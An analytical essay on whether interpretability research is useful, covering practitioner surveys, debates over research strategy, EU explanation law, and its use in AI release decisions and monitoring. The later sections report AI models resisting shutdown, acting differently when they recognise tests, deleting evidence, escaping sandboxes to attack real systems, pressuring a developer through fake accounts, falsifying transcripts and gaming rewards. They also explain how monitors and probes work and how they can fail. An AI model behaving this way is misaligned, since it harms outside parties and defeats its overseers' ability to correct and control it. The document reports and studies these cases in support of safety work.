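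A citation shows that someone found a paper worth mentioning, but they might have built the same model without reading it. An engineer who fixes a fault after reading a paper may never cite it. Mosbach and colleagues also point out that citations don't measure effects on users' trust or on regulation.

In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents considered interpretability important, but people who answer a survey about interpretability are probably more interested in it than most. Only one respondent worked in industry without being a researcher. By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes responses to the field's work that range from scepticism to dismissal.

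One respondent complained that the survey asked whether interpretability was useful, but not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. This is a serious gap, because a field can help everyone a little and still be a poor use of those resources.

Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a major machine learning conference, had at least one reviewer who wrote that the work was not actionable enough. This is a high share for a workshop on that subject, although one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count. The other 78.2% drew no such criticism, but this doesn't mean that anyone acted on them.

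### People who tried the tools at work

Interviews come closer to measuring use. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of explaining language models, ten from industry and five from universities. All of them had used SHAP or LIME, two feature attribution methods that change the words in a text and measure how the prediction changes. One said using them had helped show why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims. But 11 of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their purposes.

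Practitioners had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation was good, or which of two conflicting explanations to believe. Explanations that made sense to an engineer often meant nothing to a client. Some methods were too slow to use while a customer waited, and some of the software was no longer maintained. For large language models, the usual methods took too much computation to be practical.

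Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 people to get these 15, and considered only those who already knew the subject, so the sample does not cover companies that never tried the tools. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of 18 practitioners at one large technology company, found that the practitioners had nearly identical difficulties although they worked on different tasks. Some difficulties were organisational, because an investigation usually involved several teams with no standard way of working. Even people who called themselves experts seemed to need regular help with the methods.

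*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners have increasingly used such tools since 2023, and now adapt SHAP and LIME explanations to the people who will read them. This is compatible with the complaints, since a company may use a tool it finds inadequate when a client or regulator wants some explanation. Wider use is also not evidence that the tools help, since several of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed trusted their tools because the tools were popular.

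### Judging work by what people do with it

None of this evidence shows what people would have done without the interpretation. In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed making that comparison the standard for actionable work. Under their proposal, the decisions the work leads to must also serve a purpose outside interpretability, such as making a model safer or helping a doctor decide when to overrule it.

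They rate actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies what to do. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low, and instructions that someone could carry out rate high. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A paper that specifies a change to a model but reports no test of it rates high on concreteness and low on validation.

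The AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues rates high on both because it used the network's concepts to teach grandmasters and tested the result. A 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues rates low on both. It proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which a pattern in the text retrieves associated information, but it did not recommend a use for this idea.

The AlphaZero study was only a proof of concept, so its "high" validation rating means that the researchers tested the action, not that the evidence is strong. Geva and colleagues' idea later contributed to methods for editing facts in models, which Orgad and colleagues rate high on both dimensions. A low rating when a paper comes out is therefore a poor guide to what it will lead to.

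Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to say who could act on their findings, and they distinguish five audiences:

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of single training examples; ways to change behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy models | Fix faults in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
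| Experts such as clinicians | Check the model's reasoning; improve their own procedures | Explanations in the terms of their field |
| End users | Trust or override an answer | Reasons in ordinary language; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Summaries of the whole system |

Their strictest requirement is comparison with a baseline, because researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. Suppose steering reduces a chatbot's mistaken refusals by 30% and rewording the prompt reduces them by 28%. Steering looks very effective compared with no treatment, but it beats the simpler method by only two percentage points. They cite AxBench, on which prompting beat every interpretability method at steering, as an example. They also ask whether a result holds in other models and whether the change leaves unrelated abilities intact.

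Some interpretability research seems to have changed what people build. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Orgad and colleagues report that research on induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. In robotics, researchers estimated which training demonstrations were harming a robot's performance, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are a small part of the literature. They attribute this partly to incentives, since conferences accept new methods that have no application, while reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering.

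One weakness of the definition is that a successful application doesn't prove that an insight reflects how the model really works. Success is some evidence of this, as Orgad and colleagues argue, but an unfaithful interpretation can be useful too, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system. Faithfulness therefore still needs its own test, which Orgad and colleagues include among their criteria.

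The other weakness is that an audit would not count as actionable if it found nothing wrong and the company released its model as planned, because the audit did not change the decision. Such an audit may still have been worth doing, since a different finding would have stopped the release. A better test would be whether the decision depended on the result.

### The case for working from concrete problems

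Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change in its work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues urge more researchers to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress on a proxy task, a task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. If the goal is to uncover hidden aims in future models, the proxy task might be auditing a model with a planted fault. Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its priorities in a similar direction.

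Their best argument comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) during much of 2024. They judged each one by how accurately it reproduced activations with few active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given reduction in error meant for someone using an SAE. They learned far more from practical tasks, such as the comparison with linear probes on harmful requests.

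They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the system would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, and the model seemed confused about which of two instructions to follow. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. This explanation may not hold for every model, because another research group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

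A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers working with the team compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that the two models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They guessed that the base model could already backtrack and correct itself but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

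### The case for curiosity

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, responded the same month with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which compares studying neural networks to Galileo's use of the telescope. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. A few years later, Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because the telescope could pick out distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky and saw moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar opportunity because they are a second example of intelligence, and one that researchers can take apart to study what thinking, belief and meaning are.

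The strongest argument on this side is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. The paper on memory in language models is an example from interpretability research. One reader of the DeepMind post made the same argument about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially within ten years.

The DeepMind post contains some evidence for this view. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked a practical question, whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have made no progress if it had started with a task.

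They also accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and want part of the field to pursue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it because it is more enjoyable, and that researchers can easily lose months on a question that leads nowhere. They advise exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could show the idea is wrong. They think Lindsey's team can work under looser rules because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

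Stories about Galileo can't show how much curiosity a field needs, because people tend to forget the curious people who found nothing. Bau's position is also milder than his story suggests. When a reader objected that Galileo was pursuing one of the great scientific debates of his time, Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the text. He thinks the most important thing interpretability can do is improve people's own understanding, and he recommends the AlphaZero study, which Orgad and colleagues also treat as an example to follow.

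### When a proxy task stops tracking its goal

A more serious objection to the pragmatic approach is that success on a proxy task can stop indicating progress toward the real goal without anyone noticing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceived people more carefully. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal. But this works only if someone thinks of the right failure, and the goal usually concerns future models that nobody can test yet.

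Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. A score of zero was bound to raise suspicion, but researchers might have mistaken a fall of a few points for progress. The 8% figure also needs checking, because the subtraction itself might have encouraged misbehaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt that it did.

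*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, raises the related worry that if researchers keep only the methods that beat prompting on some measure, they will drop methods that reveal how a model works but don't improve any score. The loss would be hard to see because the measure would still be going up.

The best reply is that research without a proxy task has the same problem. SAE researchers tried for a long time to reduce reconstruction error, which was also a stand-in for what they wanted, without checking whether it tracked anything useful. The objection is therefore a better reason to use several tasks and replace them often than to use none.

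Tasks also differ in how complete and precise an interpretation they need. In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team says interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at giving complete or precise accounts. The team would therefore rather investigate whether a model that did something harmful was malicious or confused than try to prove that a model is safe. This is a sensible choice for researchers, but it doesn't give auditors the evidence they often need that a problem is absent.

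Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work remains necessary and that not all research has to be actionable immediately. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to divide researchers' time, and the surveys can't resolve it. Resolving it would require following many projects of both kinds from the start, including those that failed, and counting how many led to anything.

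## Use in release decisions, monitoring and law

Companies that release AI models now publish a good deal of the evidence behind their decisions. Each new model comes with a system card, a long report on how the company tested it. In 2026, companies also investigated several cases in which their models attacked real computer systems. Readers can use these documents to ask whether a particular decision would have been different without an interpretation.

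### Suppressing a model's suspicion of a test

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 52,000 test runs of scenarios that tempted it to do things like blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's research, it took a deceptive action only twice. But it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rate of deception.

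Anthropic's researchers therefore suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by steering its activations, then measured its behaviour again. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, they used two kinds of direction in the activations. Some came from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one about an AI talking with a user and one about an AI being tested. The researchers steered the model away from the "test" side while it worked through 100 invented scenarios that each offered a chance to misbehave.

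Without steering, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests less often. It misbehaved in 0–5% of scenarios when most of the directions were suppressed, and in 8–9% with the most effective ones. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehaviour, so the result was probably not just the effect of a strong disturbance.

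The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios with nothing suppressed. Anthropic emphasises that Sonnet 4.5 stayed below this rate, but a gap of two or three scenarios out of 100 could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that Sonnet 4.5 was no worse than its predecessor. The gap was much larger on a test of research sabotage, where suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, suppression caused no misbehaviour.

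In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been sharing the company's secrets with students. A compliance scan was coming, but the model could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally it refused to do so, and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed one direction, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model does not write it down. However, the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which models usually do when they misbehave without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model carry out every available action without thinking, or may have damaged its reasoning.

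The same features explained little of the model's ordinary variation. Across 1,000 responses from an earlier version, they were only slightly better than chance at predicting which would be misaligned. Suppressing the features also affected that version more, sometimes raising its misbehaviour above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that part of the improvement during training came from recognising tests and part was real. It added that the model need not have been deceiving anyone, because recognising a test might remind it of its principles.

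Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. The suppression experiment supported that judgement by answering a specific doubt, since its worst result was about as bad as that of a model already in use. The experiment had less influence on the choice of safeguards, which Anthropic based on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

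Anthropic would probably have released the model even without the experiment, since the behavioural results were excellent. But if the suppressed model had misbehaved in 60% of the scenarios, it is hard to believe that Anthropic would have released the model unchanged. The decision therefore seems to have depended on the result, even though the result did not change it. We could be surer of this if Anthropic had set a rate of misbehaviour in advance that would delay the release.

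### System cards and training decisions in 2026

Evidence from models' internals was a regular part of Anthropic's system cards by 2026, but its effect on decisions is harder to see. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations. The company found only modest effects on behaviour and described this awareness as a trend to watch, but the finding gave it no reason to hold the model back.

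In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training and changed the training tasks before resuming, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was piling up disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. The signs were visible in the model's own text, so the decision did not require an interpretation of its activations.

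### Investigations of real attacks

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation.

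Anthropic's first account accepted this explanation. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from what the model said about them. Its researchers now thought the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The best evidence for this came from experiments on the model's inputs:

- When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from a real system. In the original run, the model had said so about 1% of the time.
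- The researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often as before.
- When a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route.

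The researchers also looked for doubts that the model had not written down. They used the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The output of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called it simulated.

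Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own. That seems right, because NLA descriptions contain fabrications, and text about whether an environment is simulated may well prompt a description that calls it real. It would help to know how often an NLA produces the same signal during a simulated exercise.

The evidence that the models were rationalising is weaker still. In another incident, an unreleased research model attacked outside systems after its assigned target went offline. When researchers asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued anyway. The NLA repeatedly described rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and the researchers found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But at most 15 of the answers to this question could have been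 of that kind, and at a rate of about 5%, we would expect fewer than one to show the signal. The comparison is therefore weak evidence unless other questions supplied many more such answers.

Anthropic's researchers say they trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience with them. This is odd, since their investigation found the model's own account unreliable, but they are open about giving the internal evidence less weight.

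The interpretability results also came too late to affect Anthropic's main decisions. By the end of August, while the analysis was still under way, Anthropic had paused its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, some training. It had also built a system to block escape attempts and moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation. These steps would have been sensible whether the model was confused, reckless or dishonest. Knowing which it was matters more for retraining the model, but Anthropic found no single cause in the training.

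In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This time the institute had enabled internet access on purpose. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. Interpretability might help to settle this, since an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could at least show whether suppressing that recognition brings the behaviour back.

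Investigators of another major incident apparently had no evidence from inside the models. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to falsify these records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no uses of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report. The investigators also could not query the main model involved.

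Henry takes this as a reason to read what a model computes as well as what it writes, and the falsified transcripts are a good argument for doing so. But OpenAI said its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. So monitoring written reasoning, which is simpler, would probably have been enough to prevent this incident.

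### Monitors that read activations

Companies use internal evidence most regularly in monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers. Probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations, pass suspicious cases to another AI model for review. An investigative agent and then an automated investigation follow, and people respond to the cases that remain.

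A probe can be useful in such a system even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, of which 20 involve serious misbehaviour. A probe that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless sessions passes on 18 real cases and about 20,000 false alarms. If the reviewing model also catches 90% and wrongly flags one harmless session in 200, about 16 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, which is few enough for people to read. But the system misses about four of the 20 cases, and the later layers cannot recover any that the probe missed.

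Marks's objection to the probe experiments also applies here, because a probe that only sorts cases is hardly an interpretation. A reviewer can use it to decide which cases to examine, but not to learn what the model was doing in them. An NLA produces a description that the reviewer can compare with the transcript, but it takes far more computation and the description may be wrong.

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into tools that turn activations into text. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. The team had long aimed to understand networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That had proved difficult, while turning activations into text was proving practical. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production.

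Lindsey gives other reasons for the change. The company increasingly needs to explain incidents like those of 2026, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models also do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring what they write is less reliable. The team still does some basic research, including work on how training in one situation affects behaviour in others.

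The Mythos 5 incident shows why a second source of evidence would help. When Anthropic replayed the incident, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning missed the behaviour because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that read the activations might have been less affected by that reasoning. But Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of its public model, Claude Fable 5, would also have blocked it, so a method that did not depend on activations would again have been enough.

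Anthropic's team does not consider its activation-based monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring, likewise warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that little is known about how well they work. An outsider needs to know how many real cases a monitor misses and how many it catches that cheaper monitors do not. A monitor that catches only half of all cases is still valuable if cheaper monitors would have missed most of the cases it catches.

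### METR's review of a low-risk claim

A company also has to decide whether the overall risk from its models is acceptable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

The argument consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment across most situations. Four arguments support this claim, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability presumably contributes most to the last of these. Other claims cover misalignment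 that appears only in certain contexts and the safeguards that would limit the harm. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

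This implies that interpretability had little effect on METR's conclusion. If a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe, the conclusion holds whatever its activations show. But the argument from limited ability weakens as models become more capable. Conclusions like METR's will then have to rely more on evidence about what a model is trying to do, including evidence from its internals.

The review was a fairly light check, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. They could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could not repeat its measurements. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

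### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI did something similar in November 2026, when it announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works inside the company within an agreed scope. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The involvement of Goodfire, the interpretability company that argued for returning to neurons, is the clearest sign that interpretability has a place in this work. An outside team with access to a model's activations could directly check a company's claims about them, which few outsiders have been able to do. How much Goodfire can check will depend on the scope of its work, especially whether it can run its own interventions or only read results that OpenAI supplies.

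*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), from Apollo, proposes that assessors test six specific claims about a company's monitoring system. These include that monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect an AI agent running without permission, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The last claim is hard to establish because companies often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the models they monitor. An activation probe avoids part of this problem because it is too simple to have aims of its own, though a model might still learn to produce activations that the probe misclassifies.

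An assessor's findings can affect a release only if they arrive before it. If OpenAI can ask the assessor to delay publishing them, the public may not learn of a problem until the model is in use, although OpenAI would know earlier.

### Whether an interpretation can justify trust

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for using interpretations in release decisions. He hoped that researchers would one day be able to give a model something like a brain scan, revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power along with other flaws. Developers would scan the model, correct what they found and scan it again. Amodei expected Anthropic to use such tests when deciding whether to deploy its most capable models. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

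His strongest argument is that adding more behavioural tests will not expose a model that recognises them all and behaves well only when tested. A scan of the model's internals does not rely on the model mistaking a test for ordinary use. It also gives an independent check on training, provided that developers do not train the model to produce good scan results.

Less than two weeks later, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in effect replied with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), arguing that no current approach, including interpretability, is likely to give highly reliable assurance that a powerful model is not deceptive. Interpretability methods leave part of the computation unexplained, and deception could be in that part. Researchers also have no reliable way to measure whether they have missed something important. They might find convincing evidence of deception,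 but finding none would not prove that the model is not deceptive.

Nanda recommended using interpretability together with behavioural tests and the reading of written reasoning, which he pointed out are also unreliable. Internal methods can help to detect test awareness, monitor a model in use, and explain strange behaviour that other methods have detected. Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted similar uses.

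The middle view is that interpretability should be one line of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. How much it adds depends on whether it fails on the same models as the other evidence. If $B$ means that behavioural tests miss a dangerous model and $I$ means that internal methods miss it, the chance that both miss it is

$$P(B \cap I) = P(B)\,P(I \mid B)$$

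Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of dangerous models and internal methods miss 60%. If the failures are independent, 18% of dangerous models get past both. If internal methods miss every model that behavioural tests miss, 30% get past both, so the interpretation doesn't improve detection.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is good evidence for the middle view because the internal method addressed a known reason the behavioural tests might have been wrong. But nobody has measured $P(I \mid B)$ for dangerous models that arise naturally, and success rates on planted faults are still too low for a clean report to be very reassuring. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. Amodei's goal for 2027 therefore looks out of reach, at least if "reliably" means well enough for a company to release a model mainly because its internals look safe.

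Nanda's argument is more convincing for now, though it is about current methods and does not rule out better ones. An interpretation can justify distrust more easily than trust. If researchers found a mechanism in a model that inserted faults into code, and confirmed it by intervention, that alone would be a good reason to stop the model's release.

### The ruling on credit scores

The law on explanations developed mostly around decisions about individuals, and credit is the standard example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated system makes an important decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this required.

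The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute over an automated credit assessment on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the assessment, by Dun & Bradstreet, suggested that the customer might not pay. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, but the firm resisted giving details, citing trade secrets.

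The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

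A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's right. The explanation is meant to let people challenge the decision, so it must contain enough information for them to do that.

### What the ruling requires of a bank's model

The word "actually" makes this partly a requirement of faithfulness. Consider the applicant whom a bank's neural network refused because of an old default combined with her postcode. The letters the bank might send her fare differently under the ruling:

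| What the bank tells her | Does it match how the network decided? | Would it probably satisfy the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight and activation | Yes | No, because she could not understand it |
| Her income was too low, which is untrue | No | No, because the network did not apply that reason |
| Her old default and her postcode counted against her | Yes | Yes, if it explains how they affected the result |
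| A lower card balance would have led to approval | Only in part | Doubtful, because it omits the main reasons |

The last letter shows where the legal and technical standards differ. The Court suggested saying how a change in the data would have altered the result, which describes the network's behaviour. A bank can find that out by running the network on altered applications, without knowing how it works inside. An interchange intervention goes further and tests whether the network computes particular steps on the way to its answer. If two networks gave the same answer as each other on every application, the same statement about changed data would be true of both, but they could still need different interpretations under causal abstraction.

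For most applicants, the behavioural answer is the more useful one. It is also better than a list of the highest scores from a feature attribution method such as SHAP, which many banks would naturally send. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores cannot in general show whether a change in income would raise or lower the network's output. A bank that wants to follow the Court's suggestion should test the change directly.

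The bank can still choose which change to mention, which is the weakness that Bordt and colleagues identified in counterfactual explanations. The requirement to explain the principles actually applied seems to rule out omitting the postcode, but the applicant would have to suspect the omission before she could complain. The regulator or court that sees the disputed information is much better placed to find the omission.

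The ruling also sets no standard of accuracy. Researchers can state how far an interpretation may depart from the network, as Sun and Toneva do with the number η, or report the proportion of interventions whose effects it predicts correctly. A court would probably have to ask whether any error mattered in this applicant's case, because an interpretation that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a single decision.

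### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. These instructions must describe any features for explaining the output only "where applicable", so the Article does not require a particular interpretability method or even a readable model.

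Article 86 gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some cases that the GDPR may not. The GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, though the EU Court of Justice has held that a credit score can count as such a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 can also apply when a loan officer considers the network's score along with other evidence. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

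The two Articles depend on each other in practice. A bank that buys its credit model from another company has to explain the decision to the applicant, but it may know only what the supplier's instructions contain. If the instructions give the model's overall accuracy and list its inputs, the bank can describe the model in general terms. To explain what mattered to one applicant, the bank or the supplier still needs to run the model on altered data.

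"Main elements" is also harder to apply to a neural network than to a points system, where the main element is the one that took away the most points. In the applicant's case, neither the default nor the postcode alone would have led to a refusal, so the main element is the combination. An attribution method would assign each a share of the result, and different methods would assign different shares. It would be more accurate for the bank to tell her that removing either one would have changed the result.

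Both Articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13. For credit assessment, these duties now start on 2 December 2027. The postponement does not seem to cover Article 86 directly, because that Article is in a different chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed, so it is doubtful that a refused applicant can rely on it before December 2027.

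Until then, she already has rights under the GDPR and the ruling. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also entitles consumers to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, including an explanation of the logic and risks involved.

Some banks look inside their models even though the law on individual explanations does not require it. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Such a method could help a bank notice that its model had begun to rely on something it should not. Without it, a bank could give every applicant a truthful explanation by rerunning its network on altered data and never learn that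 the network was inferring race from the other inputs.
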